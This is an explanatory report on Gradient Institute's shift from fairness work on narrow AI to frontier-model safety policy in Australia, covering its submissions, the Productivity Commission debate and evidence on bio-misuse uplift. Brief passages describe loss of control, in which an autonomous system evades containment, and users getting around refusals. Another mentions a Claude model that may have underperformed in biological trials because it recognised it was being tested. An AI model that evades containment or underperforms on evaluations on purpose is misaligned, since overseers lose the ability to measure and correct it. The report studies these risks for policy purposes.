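# Gradient Institute's shift toward frontier AI safety and large language model risks

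## Gradient Institute's work on fairness and ethics, and how it has continued

Gradient Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in Sydney, Australia, that studies artificial intelligence (AI) and advises governments, companies and charities on its use. The insurer IAG, the University of Sydney and Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO, announced its creation on 13 December 2018, though the institute dates its start to 2019. According to CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Bill Simpson-Young left his post as director of engineering and design at Data61 to become chief executive. Tiberio Caetano, co-founder of the IAG subsidiary Ambiata, became chief scientist. Both still hold those positions. Gradient Institute now lists IAG and the university as its foundation members, but not Data61, which was a joint funder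 in the early years according to MINT Lab's *The Gradient Institute*.

The institute's early work concerned narrow AI, meaning a model built for one task, such as scoring credit applications or reading number plates. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Because many jobs consist largely of reading and writing, one language model can both summarise a contract and write software. It is therefore a type of general-purpose AI, meaning a model that can do many different tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for. In 2023, the institute used the narrower term "frontier model" to mean a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety.

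### The early view of harm

In April 2019 the Australian Government published a discussion paper on AI ethics and asked for comments. Caetano and Simpson-Young (2019), in *Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation*, gave two reasons why automated decisions were already hurting people. The first was that most organisations had not designed their systems to avoid harm. The second was that a model can learn only from what happened, not what should have happened, so an organisation that follows its predictions blindly will repeat old inequalities and often enlarge them. Their Australian example was "Robo-debt", in which the welfare agency Centrelink estimated people's debts by averaging, did not properly account for the uncertainty in those estimates, and sent out notices that were often for far more than people owed.

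They held people responsible for what AI systems do. "AI systems have no agency", they wrote; people choose the goals and decide what a system can and can't do. They therefore proposed stating ethical aims in mathematics. A computer can't act on the instruction "be fair", but it can set prices to maximise total profit on condition that the profit margins on men and women differ by no more than 10%.

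Designers can easily choose the wrong quantity, though. Gradient Institute's December 2019 white paper, *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI*, describes an American algorithm that picked patients for a special care programme. Its designers wanted to find the patients at greatest risk, and used the expected cost of future treatment as a stand-in for health. Black patients cost less than white patients who were equally ill, probably because they had poorer access to care. As a result, the algorithm turned Black patients away more often, though nobody intended this.

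### The 2020 simulation

A year later the institute quantified this view. In *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2020) simulated an electricity retailer that uses AI to choose its customers. Gradient Institute led the technical work on the paper, a joint project with the Australian Human Rights Commission, Data61 and two consumer organisations, CHOICE and the Consumer Policy Research Centre. These partners did not endorse the simulation's results or tools.

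The imagined retailer wants to offer its cheaper, market-competitive contracts only to people who will be profitable. A simulator generates records of fictitious customers, usually 10,000. Each record contains features, such as income or age, and whether that customer was profitable. A logistic regression then learns from these records to predict whether a customer will be profitable. It adds up the features with different weights and converts the total into a probability. New applicants who score above a threshold get an offer. Lattimore and colleagues used invented data partly to protect privacy and partly because real data tend to contain several biases at once, which makes it hard to study any one of them.

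They checked the resulting decisions in three ways:

- **Selection parity:** does the same share of each group get an offer?
- **Equal opportunity:** among people who would be profitable, does the same share of each group get an offer?
- **Precision parity:** among people who get an offer, does the same share of each group turn out to be profitable?

They also distinguished three possible sources of unequal results. The first is society, as when a pay gap makes men more profitable customers on average. The second is the data, which can be out of date, unrepresentative or wrong. The third is the design of the system, such as a model too simple to capture differences between groups. They mostly reserved the term "algorithmic bias" for problems of data and design.

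Five scenarios followed, each with a correction. The table shows the figures Lattimore and colleagues reported for the disadvantaged group. "Offers" compares the system's selection rate for that group with its rate for everyone else, and "accuracy" is the share of predictions about the group that were correct.

| Disadvantaged group | Source of the inequality | Correction | Offers, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
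|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | Lower average incomes | Lower the threshold for this group | 25% less often; 2% less often | 87%; 79% |
| Women | Outdated data | Retrain on current data | 16% less often; 1% less often | 88%; 93% |
| South-east Asian Australians | Labels distorted by staff prejudice | Remove the distortion | 10% less often; 1% less often | 93%; 94% |
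| People under 25 | Under 1% of the training data | Add 900 records | 23% more often; not reported | 87%; 90% |
| People under 25 | Age withheld from the model | Restore age | 18% less often; 5% more often | 91%; 94% |

Only one correction reduced accuracy. It concerned Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, whom the model passed over because they earn less on average, even though both the data and the model were accurate. Lowering the threshold nearly equalised the offers, but the people selected from this group were then profitable 23% less often than others selected, up from 8% before the change. The retailer could therefore expect to cancel debts and absorb the cost. In every other scenario, accuracy held steady or rose for both groups. In one, outdated data had led the retailer to turn away women who would have paid their bills, so the same correction improved both fairness and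 profit. The choice is harder when a model accurately reflects an unequal society, because someone then has to decide to bear the cost of making its decisions fairer.

Companies often reach for a cheaper fix, which is to delete the sensitive column. It did poorly here. With sex removed, the model put a heavy negative weight on browsing history, which correlates with sex, and the gap in offers to women shrank only from 16% to 10%. In the last scenario the deletion of age was itself the cause of the unfairness. (Lattimore and colleagues class that one as a data problem in one passage and a design problem in another, so the boundary between their categories is not sharp.)

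The case of the south-east Asian customers fits least well with the paper's general optimism. Lattimore and colleagues imagined call-centre staff who grant fewer payment extensions to people with south-east Asian names or accents. Those customers run up late fees and are then recorded as unprofitable. The model looks almost perfectly fair when judged against those records, with gaps of 1% on both equal opportunity and precision parity. The 10% gap in offers is a clue, but a real difference in income could produce the same gap. The researchers knew about the prejudice because they had written it into the simulator, but a real retailer would have only the records and would need outside evidence, such as a comparison of how its staff answer different callers.

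### What this work took for granted

This work traces harm to the purpose an organisation gives a system, the data it supplies and the design it chooses. The harm falls on identifiable people, such as a woman refused a contract or a patient refused care, and whoever deploys the system can test for it before launch, measure it and reduce it. The retailer's model is harmless until the retailer uses it to choose customers, so the whole problem is what the institute later called application risk (risk from a particular use) rather than development risk (risk already present in a model once it is built). The work barely covers more capable systems. The 2020 paper is about narrow AI and describes artificial general intelligence as "largely theoretical today".

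In its 2019 white paper, Gradient Institute warned that automated decisions were influencing the long-term direction of society in ways that are hard to predict, which is a harm without an identifiable victim. Its staff also thought it was sometimes impossible to encode what people really want from a system, and took that as a sign that AI might be the wrong tool. They doubted that a general law across all sectors would suit AI, and preferred to strengthen each sector's existing regulators.

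### The same work after 2023

The institute continued this work when it turned to frontier models. In June 2023, *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu, 2023) set out ways for businesses to act on the government's eight principles for ethical AI. It was written for the National AI Centre, which promotes AI adoption and was then run by CSIRO. The practices belong to the same area as the 2020 paper and include impact assessments, data curation, fairness measures and pilot studies, according to CSIRO's *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023). A survey cited in CSIRO's *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles report* helps explain the demand for this guidance, as 82% of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly, but fewer than 24% had measures in place to make sure of it.

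Gradient Institute next worked with charities. With a grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, it ran eight webinars for more than 350 people from over 140 not-for-profits, according to its *2025 Impact Report*. It also produced three online modules and a set of free governance templates, which it helped three organisations try out before release. The attendance figures don't measure what the organisations did differently afterwards.

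Some of those templates went on to a much larger audience. In July 2025 the National AI Centre, by now part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department), engaged the institute to help write national advice for business, and the government released the result in October as the *Guidance for AI Adoption*. The institute did not write all of it. By its own account:

- It developed six essential practices for governing AI together with the Centre, along with the "Foundations" document that presents them.
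- It developed the templates with the Centre too: an AI policy, a screening tool, and a register in which an organisation lists the AI it uses.
- The Centre developed the more detailed "Implementation Practices" document, basing it on an earlier Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The institute was involved in that part, as were Data61 and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney.

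Gradient Institute reports that the government's business website has adopted the Guidance as its official advice on AI, and that the public vocational colleges known as TAFE teach it. In the same report, the institute claims to have shaped 80% of the Department's AI guides for industry from 2019 to 2025, but that figure counts any guide "co-written or influenced" by the institute, so it may include guides on which the institute had very little effect.

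As in 2020, the deployer is the one who has to act, but the means have changed. A small business that fills in a register and a screening form is keeping track of what it uses and who is responsible for it, rather than retraining a model or comparing selection rates between groups.

The institute also continues research closer to its original questions. It is a partner with the Australian National University, the University of Sydney and IAG in a project on how to make insurance socially responsible in the age of AI, funded by an Australian Research Council grant. Caetano and Simpson-Young discussed a version of this problem in 2019. It may seem permissible for an insurer to price by location if where a car is kept affects the risk of an accident, but the same price may discriminate indirectly if race correlates with location. They called the conflict between direct and indirect discrimination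 an open problem.

### How the institute has described itself

When the institute launched in 2018, its founders said it would research the ethics of AI and develop ethical AI systems, aiming for a "world where all systems behave ethically". The 2020 bias paper similarly describes it as an independent nonprofit that "researches, designs and develops ethical AI systems", and neither description mentions safety.

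By November 2023, safety came first in the institute's description of its work, and ethics was still included. Scoop's *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release about a gift from a technology studio, describes the institute as working to build "safety, ethics, accountability and transparency into AI systems".

By 2026 Gradient Institute was working for the "safe, responsible, and human-centred adoption of artificial intelligence". This summary of its purpose no longer includes the word "ethical" or the ambition to build ethical systems. The institute now offers to help the people who make decisions about AI understand it. In *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit*, the institute says it was founded to meet a need for "independent, science-based clarity" about AI's capabilities, risks and impacts. In 2018 its founders instead talked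 about embedding ethics in machine learning and gave biased recruitment as their example. In Gradient Institute's *Our Team*, the staff still want ethics to be "an integral part of data science and machine learning systems" and hope the technology will make the world fairer.

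## The 2023 case for regulating the development of frontier models

In late April 2023 Caetano told a conference at the University of Sydney that regulators were overlooking computing power ("compute"), the resource that makes language models more capable, while they studied the models' algorithms and the data developers feed into them. The Australian Financial Review reported the speech in *Watch for 'bad actors' in AI power struggle, regulators urged*, and the institute summarised it on 1 May in *Regulators urged to monitor the AI power struggle closely for potential risks* (2023).

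Extra compute normally just makes a program run faster, but in AI, Caetano said, "it gets smarter, too", because larger models acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. The algorithms are public and the data are free on the internet, so a "bad actor" with a hundred million dollars could build a powerful system without being accountable to anyone. By this reasoning, compute is the only input such a person has to buy, so it is the obvious one for regulators to monitor. Caetano called for global "compute governance". He also wanted governments to strengthen sector regulators and create "AI dedicated agencies", according to a LinkedIn News post by McCarthy.

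### Application risk and development risk

The Department consulted the public on AI regulation from June to August 2023. McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) wrote the institute's reply of 26 July, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. They divided AI risk by cause into application risk, which comes from how somebody uses a system, and development risk, which comes from building the model itself. For example, a bank whose fraud detector raises too many false alarms has an application risk.

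The government's discussion paper had outlined a scheme that would rate each system's impact, place it in a preset tier, and apply the controls listed for that tier. McCalman and colleagues thought this would handle application risk badly. Risk has several dimensions, and a single rating can't show that a system is very likely to discriminate but very unlikely to spread misinformation. No control works against every risk, either. Better training data might make a hiring tool fairer, for instance, without stopping its owner from leaking applicants' details. A preset list would therefore miss some dangers while making businesses pay for measures that don't help. McCalman and colleagues also expected the scheme to clash with existing sector rules and to leave loopholes, because experts disagree on what counts as AI and a developer could adjust a product until it fell outside the definition.

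For narrow AI, they thought existing law was probably enough, with some updates, because such a model can do damage only within its one task. A fraud detector, for example, can't give harmful dietary advice. They asked the government to make sure regulators were applying current law to AI, to give guidance where the law was unclear, and to amend it where AI created a new risk. They listed privacy, anti-discrimination and consumer law first. They also proposed a new expert body to support the regulators, so that each one didn't have to hire its own specialists. The institute had already expressed a preference for sector regulators in 2019.

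### The argument about frontier models

McCalman and colleagues wrote mostly about frontier models, whose dangers they thought few Australians yet appreciated. They took their definition and much of their reasoning from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They judged that, under this definition, OpenAI's GPT-3 was almost certainly not a frontier model, while an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 almost certainly was.

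Their argument starts from how developers make these models. Developers increase the compute used in training, and abilities "emerge suddenly and unpredictably" as a by-product rather than by individual design. A larger model might turn out to be able to unscramble words, communicate in Farsi or help somebody make a weapon. Developers can't get a list of abilities by inspecting the finished model, and researchers had found several dangerous ones only after release.

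They argued that testing can't close this gap because nobody can predict how a model will respond to an entirely new sequence of prompts. A developer could in theory allow only the prompts it had already checked, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table, and there would be no point in building it.

If that is right, rules on use come too late, since a dangerous ability may lie dormant in a model until some prompt "awakens" it. McCalman and colleagues concluded that the only guarantee was to keep such abilities out during development. They compared frontier models with medicines, which must pass trials before they reach the public, and with genetically modified organisms, food and nuclear facilities. They argued that developers should likewise have "to demonstrate that their models pose no danger to public safety if released". They did not want to ban all frontier models,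 since a given model might have no dangerous abilities.

They recommended that the Australian Government:

- invest in safety standards for frontier models and in ways to verify compliance, and offer both to other countries
- lead international coordination, for example by sponsoring a United Nations General Assembly resolution
- apply and enforce compatible standards at home
- convene an expert body to follow the technology and advise on public safety, perhaps merged with the one that would support existing regulators

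They cited the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for binding agreements. Enforcement might include national licensing and legal liability. They set no threshold of computing power, despite Caetano's speech three months earlier, and left the definition of frontier models to the standards.

### The paper for the Bletchley Park summit

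On 27 October the institute published advice for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government was about to host at Bletchley Park. In *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) described the two dangers on the agenda. One was misuse, such as terrorists using a model to create a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. The other was loss of control, in which a highly autonomous system pursues aims that conflict with human ones and evades attempts to contain it. The organisers had excluded bias, misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Caetano and Simpson-Young noted this without objecting, although much of the institute's earlier work was about bias and discrimination.

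The 2023 case for regulation cited warnings from thousands of AI scientists, and dangerous abilities that had already surfaced in frontier models, as evidence that the risks were not speculative. It also included an economic explanation of why safety tends to fall further behind capability. Money buys the chips that make a model more capable, but safety requires research, which is slower. Another argument was that a catastrophe would hurt the AI industry too, as Chernobyl and Fukushima had hurt nuclear power.

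They warned that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had influenced the summit. They thought this influence was desirable because the companies understand their own models best, but dangerous because the companies might steer the outcome to entrench their lead and escape accountability. They wanted the word "liability" to feature prominently in the discussions, and they wanted that liability to cover the development and release of models as well as their use. A working group that included independent experts and advocates of open-source AI would then design a lean international body. That body would write minimum safety standards and certify that each country's rules met them. Any agreement would have to include the United States and China.

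The only role they proposed for Australia was a leading one in the diplomacy. They argued that others would accept the country as an honest broker because it had scientific expertise and little commercial stake. The paper contains no proposal for an Australian safety institute, which became Gradient Institute's main request in 2025.

In July, McCalman and colleagues wrote that language models could make it easier to produce dangerous agents. By October, Caetano and Simpson-Young were making a stronger claim, describing existing frontier models as "proven to be capable of helping non-experts cause a pandemic". Their main source, by Anderljung and colleagues, was much more cautious. It stated that no broadly capable model to date appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that licensing existing systems could impose an excessive burden.

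The October paper is also hard to reconcile with the idea of development risk. Caetano and Simpson-Young counted the early GPT-4 as a frontier model because it would explain how to make dangerous chemicals, but they didn't count the public GPT-4. Yet the public version came from the same base model, with further training to refuse such requests. If the danger is an ability that a developer has built in and a prompt can trigger, refusals don't remove it, and users were already finding ways around them.

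### How the factual claims have fared

McCalman and colleagues presented sudden emergence as a "technical fact", citing *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). That paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from how the tests were scored. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its share of perfect answers rises from about 3% to 33% to 77%. A test that accepts only perfect answers therefore shows a leap even though the skill improved smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the matter as contested.

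Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this dispute and answered it well, though the institute's submission mentions neither the dispute nor the answer. They argued that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a car crashes, are often the ones that matter. A smooth measure also helps with prediction only if somebody knows in advance which one to track. The claim that abilities emerge "unpredictably" is therefore better supported than the claim that they emerge "suddenly", which is doubtful. Even the better-supported claim may weaken with time. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), some researchers now define emergence by how well a model predicts text, instead of by its size. If abilities reliably appear at particular levels of that measure, developers could anticipate more of them.

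The evidence on biological misuse was thin in 2023. The submission relied on a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan an attack. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues point out that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. Later studies with 45 and 100 participants included that comparison and found no statistically significant benefit. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models available at the time posed no immediate risk of biological misuse.

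The largest laboratory trial so far gives a similar result for models from mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and language models. About one in twenty in each group completed the core sequence of tasks. Participants with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis suggested a modest benefit, though the result was also compatible with no benefit.

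That trial may not describe newer models. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read its transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Results for work at a computer were already stronger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

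The institute was wrong to call the danger proven in October 2023, but it had good reason to expect the danger to grow. It is still highly uncertain how much the newer abilities raise the risk of an attack, because making a weapon involves many practical obstacles besides information. The 2026 International AI Safety Report makes this point, according to a summary by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

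For chemical weapons, the submission cited an experiment in which researchers connected a language model to laboratory tools and found that it would sometimes plan a forbidden synthesis. The experiment shows that the model did not always refuse, but not how much it helps a person beyond what other sources offer. Later evidence better supports the submission's claim about cyberattacks. Criminals now use general-purpose AI in attacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

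McCalman and colleagues called their evidence on deception "theoretical". Some of the evidence is now empirical, since some models can tell a test from real use. A model would need this ability to behave well only when tested, though having it doesn't show that the model intends to deceive anyone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the example of a Claude model that did worse than expected in trials of biological assistance. It may have done so because it recognized the trials, not because it lacked the ability. The institute's later research includes work on detecting hidden capabilities.

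### Proving that a capability is absent

McCalman and colleagues wanted developers to demonstrate that a model poses no danger. They also said that a dangerous capability can go undetected in every test, and that only its absence guarantees safety. If these statements are taken literally, no developer could meet the requirement, and the rule would ban every frontier model, which they said they did not want.

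The comparison with medicines suggests that regulators could accept some uncertainty about frontier models. A drug trial gives evidence about benefits and side effects at a stated dose for a stated condition, but it doesn't prove that the drug is harmless, and doctors go on reporting problems after approval. However, regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has no defined list of uses.

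The institute's best reply is to treat the onus as a rule about who bears the consequences of uncertainty. Anderljung and colleagues proposed matching restrictions to a model's assessed risk and the uncertainty of that assessment. A developer that finds no severe risk but remains notably uncertain could release the model under restrictions, keep its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from high-risk parties, and monitor it for perhaps a year. If tests revealed dangerous uses alongside safe ones, the developer would add strong safeguards. If it couldn't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it wouldn't release the model. They also proposed counting a capability as dangerous only if it significantly adds to what people could already do without the model. The submission is compatible with this approach because it allows different controls for acceptable models with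 different levels of risk.

Some companies already act this way by choice. AAP reports that several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. *LLM Novice Uplift* similarly ends by demanding that developers and governments either show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or strengthen its guardrails before wide release.

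Even this weaker standard is hard to meet well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, describes a small trial comparing its new model with an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was a significant outlier, yet concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A small trial that finds no difference between two models can't establish that neither one helps. Comparing new models with existing ones also raises the baseline with each release, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one. A developer's tests also go out of date, since people can later connect the model to tools that extend what it can do, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes.

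### The case against regulating development

Many people in 2023 thought that rules should apply to uses of AI. The British government held that the risks of AI "depend principally on the context of its application". In a comment under McCarthy's post, a director of Australia's National AI Centre wrote that AI was "not in a regulatory vacuum", because privacy and anti-discrimination laws already covered it, and that outcomes depend as much on context as on technology. Anderljung and colleagues conceded much of this. The same writing ability can produce a company newsletter or propaganda, and a developer often can't see which. A rule aimed at the model may therefore suppress a useful ability or miss the harmful use.

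The institute agreed with this view for narrow AI but disagreed about people whom laws on use can't reach. A hospital will obey a regulator, but a terrorist or a hostile government won't, and nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread. This is a strong reason to control models that could help cause mass deaths. It is a weaker reason to control models that could persuade people, which McCalman and colleagues also listed as a danger, because lawful and unlawful persuasion can look the same.

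Others feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms. The journalist Alan Kohler warned in The New Daily (2023) against letting "possible extinction" drive out attention to lesser harms. At the conference where Caetano spoke about compute, Didar Zowghi of the National AI Centre called for a "black box" for AI, like an aircraft's flight recorder, to help investigate cases of discrimination. Varga and Yim (2023), in *Control AI or risk '1984' future*, reported that the human rights commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, was worried about disinformation. In Technology Decisions' *Experts divided on need for regulation of AI*, Dana McKay of RMIT University listed deepfakes of women, stolen creative work and Robodebt as harms. In *No 'Responsible AI' without transparency and accountability*, written for the Australia Institute, a think tank, Guiao asked the Department for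 disclosure of training data, stronger privacy law, payment for copyright holders, and a moratorium on the most harmful applications.

McCalman and colleagues did not dismiss such harms. Their first recommendation was about application risk, but they discussed it only briefly and referred readers to submissions from the actuaries' professional body and a university research centre. The worry about priorities applies more directly to the October paper, which followed the summit's agenda.

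Another objection to licensing was that it would protect the companies already in the lead. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for competition, noted in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2023) that pessimists about competition pointed to the tech giants' hold on some of the best models and to the immense computing power required. Leigh was not discussing licensing, but a costly licence would add another barrier. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, listed concentration of power and regulatory capture among the dangers of their proposal. They suggested subsidies for small developers and an exemption for models below a compute threshold that would cost roughly $100 million to reach. That would exempt nearly everyone except the leading companies, including a "bad actor" with slightly less money than the one Caetano had imagined.

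The institute took this objection seriously. McCalman and colleagues said that regulation must not stifle competition, and cited an essay from the machine-learning group fast.ai about the risk of concentrating power. Caetano and Simpson-Young wanted open-source advocates in the summit's working group. But they also wanted liability to cover open-source release, which could burden small developers most, since they can't withdraw a model after publishing it and have less money to defend themselves.

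In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (January 2024), the Australian Government kept a risk-based approach. It said this approach had consensus support among the submissions, though some had criticised risk categories much as the institute did. The government accepted that current rules did not sufficiently address frontier models and said it would consider specific obligations for developing them. Many submissions had raised these risks, so the concession can't be credited to the institute alone. The government also set up a temporary expert group and left open whether a permanent one would follow.

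## The 2025 case for a national research body, and the Australian AI Safety Institute

Simpson-Young was a member of the temporary expert group that the government set up in early 2024. The government consulted the group on the mandatory guardrails, ten legal duties for high-risk AI that the Department proposed in September 2024. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* says that the institute's staff also had input into a voluntary standard, which the guardrails closely followed. Both asked organisations to test their models, plan for risks and be open about how their systems work. They differed on the tenth item, where the voluntary standard called for consulting stakeholders and the guardrails required organisations to certify that they had complied.

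The duties were to cover high-risk uses of AI and any general-purpose model above some level of technical capability, whatever its use. The Department reasoned that such models can do so many things that nobody can adequately foresee their risks. McCalman and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2023, and neither they nor the Department set a threshold.

### The Productivity Commission's objection

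The Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic and social policy, wanted the guardrails paused. In its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), released in August, it estimated that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, though with considerable uncertainty. It feared that badly designed rules would cost Australia part of that gain, and that even the prospect of such rules could deter investors. An industry association had told it that businesses were waiting to see what the law would be, but the Commission conceded that it was hard to know how much such worries had reduced investment.

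Its main argument was that few of AI's risks are new. AI makes old harms easier to commit, so governments should first check whether existing law already deals with them. If there is a gap, they should amend that law or write a new one that applies whatever technology the offender uses. Parliament had done this in 2024 when it criminalised sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or fake. Rules specifically about AI would be a last resort.

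The guardrails reversed this order. The medical devices regulator had found that all ten guardrails had close parallels in its own rules, so manufacturers would have had to demonstrate the same things twice. The Commission therefore wanted work on the guardrails paused until agencies had finished looking for gaps and the government had acted on their findings. "Adding economy-wide regulations that specifically target AI could see Australia fall behind", Commissioner Stephen King said when the Productivity Commission released the report.

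Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) accused the Commission of accepting "the AI marketing hype" while most Australians wanted protection from unfair and unaccountable systems. Gradient Institute disagreed with the Commission only about general-purpose models. For narrow AI, it had also preferred existing law in 2023.

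### The institute's reply

Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (15 September 2025) begins with a thought experiment that replaces "AI" in the Commission's recommendations with some other new technology, such as a new form of transport. This technology has fixed capabilities, scientists understand it well, and people can control its effects by controlling how they use it. The guiding principles would not change. The institute concluded that the Commission had given sound advice about technology in general but had assumed, without arguing for it, that all AI is ordinary enough for that advice to work.

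The Commission could accept the result of this test, since it uses "technology-neutral" to mean principles that stay the same when the technology changes. But the test shows that the Commission's advice does not depend on any particular fact about AI. If some AI differs from other technologies in a way that matters to regulators, the advice will not account for it.

Transport was an awkward choice of example, though. In its final report, the Commission used motor vehicles to illustrate when neutral rules are *not* enough. Importers must show that a vehicle model meets the Australian Design Rules before anyone can drive it on the road. Australia already applies technology-specific rules, before release, to a machine that engineers understand very well, so a technology doesn't have to be exceptional to need its own rules.

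The institute nevertheless set out to show that "advanced AI" is exceptional. It took the term from the International AI Safety Report 2025, a scientific review of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses, where it means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. The institute drew three properties from the same review:

- **Nobody can predict how fast capabilities will change.** The review gives a range from "slow to extremely rapid". This concerns how quickly the technology itself becomes more capable, as distinct from how quickly people adopt it. An agency looking for gaps in its rules could finish after the models have changed.
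- **The systems are general-purpose.** The Commission told agencies to assess the extra risk in each "specific use-case", but people put these systems to many uses that nobody anticipated, and more will appear after a review has closed.
- **Scientists don't understand how the systems work.** Even developers "understand little about how their models operate internally", so the institute doubted that regulators and courts could reliably assess the risks.

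Poor understanding of how models work is a weak argument on its own, since regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism is unclear. It is a serious problem mainly when nobody can list a system's uses and test each one. The institute did base its case on the three properties together.

Gradient Institute went further than its source when it asked the government to acknowledge advanced AI's "unprecedented exceptionalism". The findings it quoted describe AI. The institute added the comparison with every earlier technology, supporting it with little more than a rhetorical question about how many technologies in history had shared all three properties. The Commission had compared AI with steam engines and electricity. Both were general-purpose, and engineers were building steam engines long before physicists could explain their efficiency. The claim that AI is exceptional therefore depends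 heavily on the pace of change, about which the institute admitted "we simply don't know what's coming".

The Commission and the institute both cited the International AI Safety Report. The Commission drew a list of harms from it, and the institute complained that the Commission had ignored its evidence about uncertainty. That complaint is fair, but the evidence doesn't settle what a government should do. A government still has to judge whether it would be worse to risk a catastrophe by waiting for more certainty or to risk losing economic benefits by acting sooner.

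The institute also said that the interim report did not distinguish between types of AI. The report did include a box that distinguished them, but it classed chatbots as narrow AI "trained for specific tasks", and the Commission's recommendations did not use the distinction. Classing chatbots as narrow AI is arguably a worse error than the one the institute alleged, because the difficulty with language models is that they are not confined to one task.

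### A retreat from regulation, or a change of order?

The institute ended its reply by asking for a national body to research, monitor and measure AI's capabilities and risks. It said the urgent need was to build the scientific capacity that sensible policy requires, "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today".

Judging by its 2025 reply, Gradient Institute had retreated from the position McCalman and colleagues took in July 2023. They had written that the dangers of frontier models "must be addressed urgently with technology-specific regulation", and had asked for a government body that would advise and also "create and potentially enforce regulation for frontier model development". The body proposed in 2025 would inform rules that somebody else might make. The reply omits licensing, liability and the developer's duty to prove a model safe. Although the institute criticised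 the Commission for assuming that a pause in the guardrails would be safe, none of its three recommendations asked the government to go ahead with them. The Human Technology Institute, by contrast, proposed a quick search for gaps in parallel with the guardrails.

There is also good evidence that the institute had only changed the order of steps. The words "not necessarily" and "today" leave room for regulation later. The institute wanted policy that could be "both preemptive and responsive", and government powers to intervene quickly where necessary. It still thought that rules organised around particular uses would not work for general-purpose systems.

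The second reading fits the text better, but the institute did not say what finding, or how much time, should lead the government to move from research to binding rules. A government that never wanted to regulate could accept everything in the reply and stay at the research stage indefinitely. The Commission's plan at least had a defined end, since agencies would finish their reviews and any remaining gaps would justify new law.

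Gradient Institute's allies, at least, may also have had political reasons to favour research. The head of Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, argued in The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* that an AI Act had merit but might face a "rocky political path". An American technology lobby had already complained to President Trump about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk models. A safety institute would avoid that fight. Gradient Institute did not give this reason, and nothing in its reply suggests it had the American lobby in mind.

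### What the Commission's final report answered

By the time the Commission completed its final report, on 10 December 2025, the government had released a National AI Plan that relied on existing law and moved away from the guardrails. The Commission welcomed this and dropped its recommendation for a pause, which was no longer needed.

The final *Harnessing data and digital technology* report lists Gradient Institute's reply among 774 submissions but does not cite it in the chapter on AI. The Commission did respond to the general worry about delay, arguing that checking existing law was an urgent form of protection and that, without this check, no one writing the guardrails could know how they would fit with other rules. It also objected for the first time that the guardrails regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping and so did not directly prevent harm.

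It did not take up the three properties. It repeated that few of AI's risks are wholly new and still told agencies to address AI one use at a time. It objected that the guardrails might cover ordinary tools such as ChatGPT, but did not discuss why a model's general capability might matter. It also dropped the box that had classed chatbots as narrow AI and did not classify them another way.

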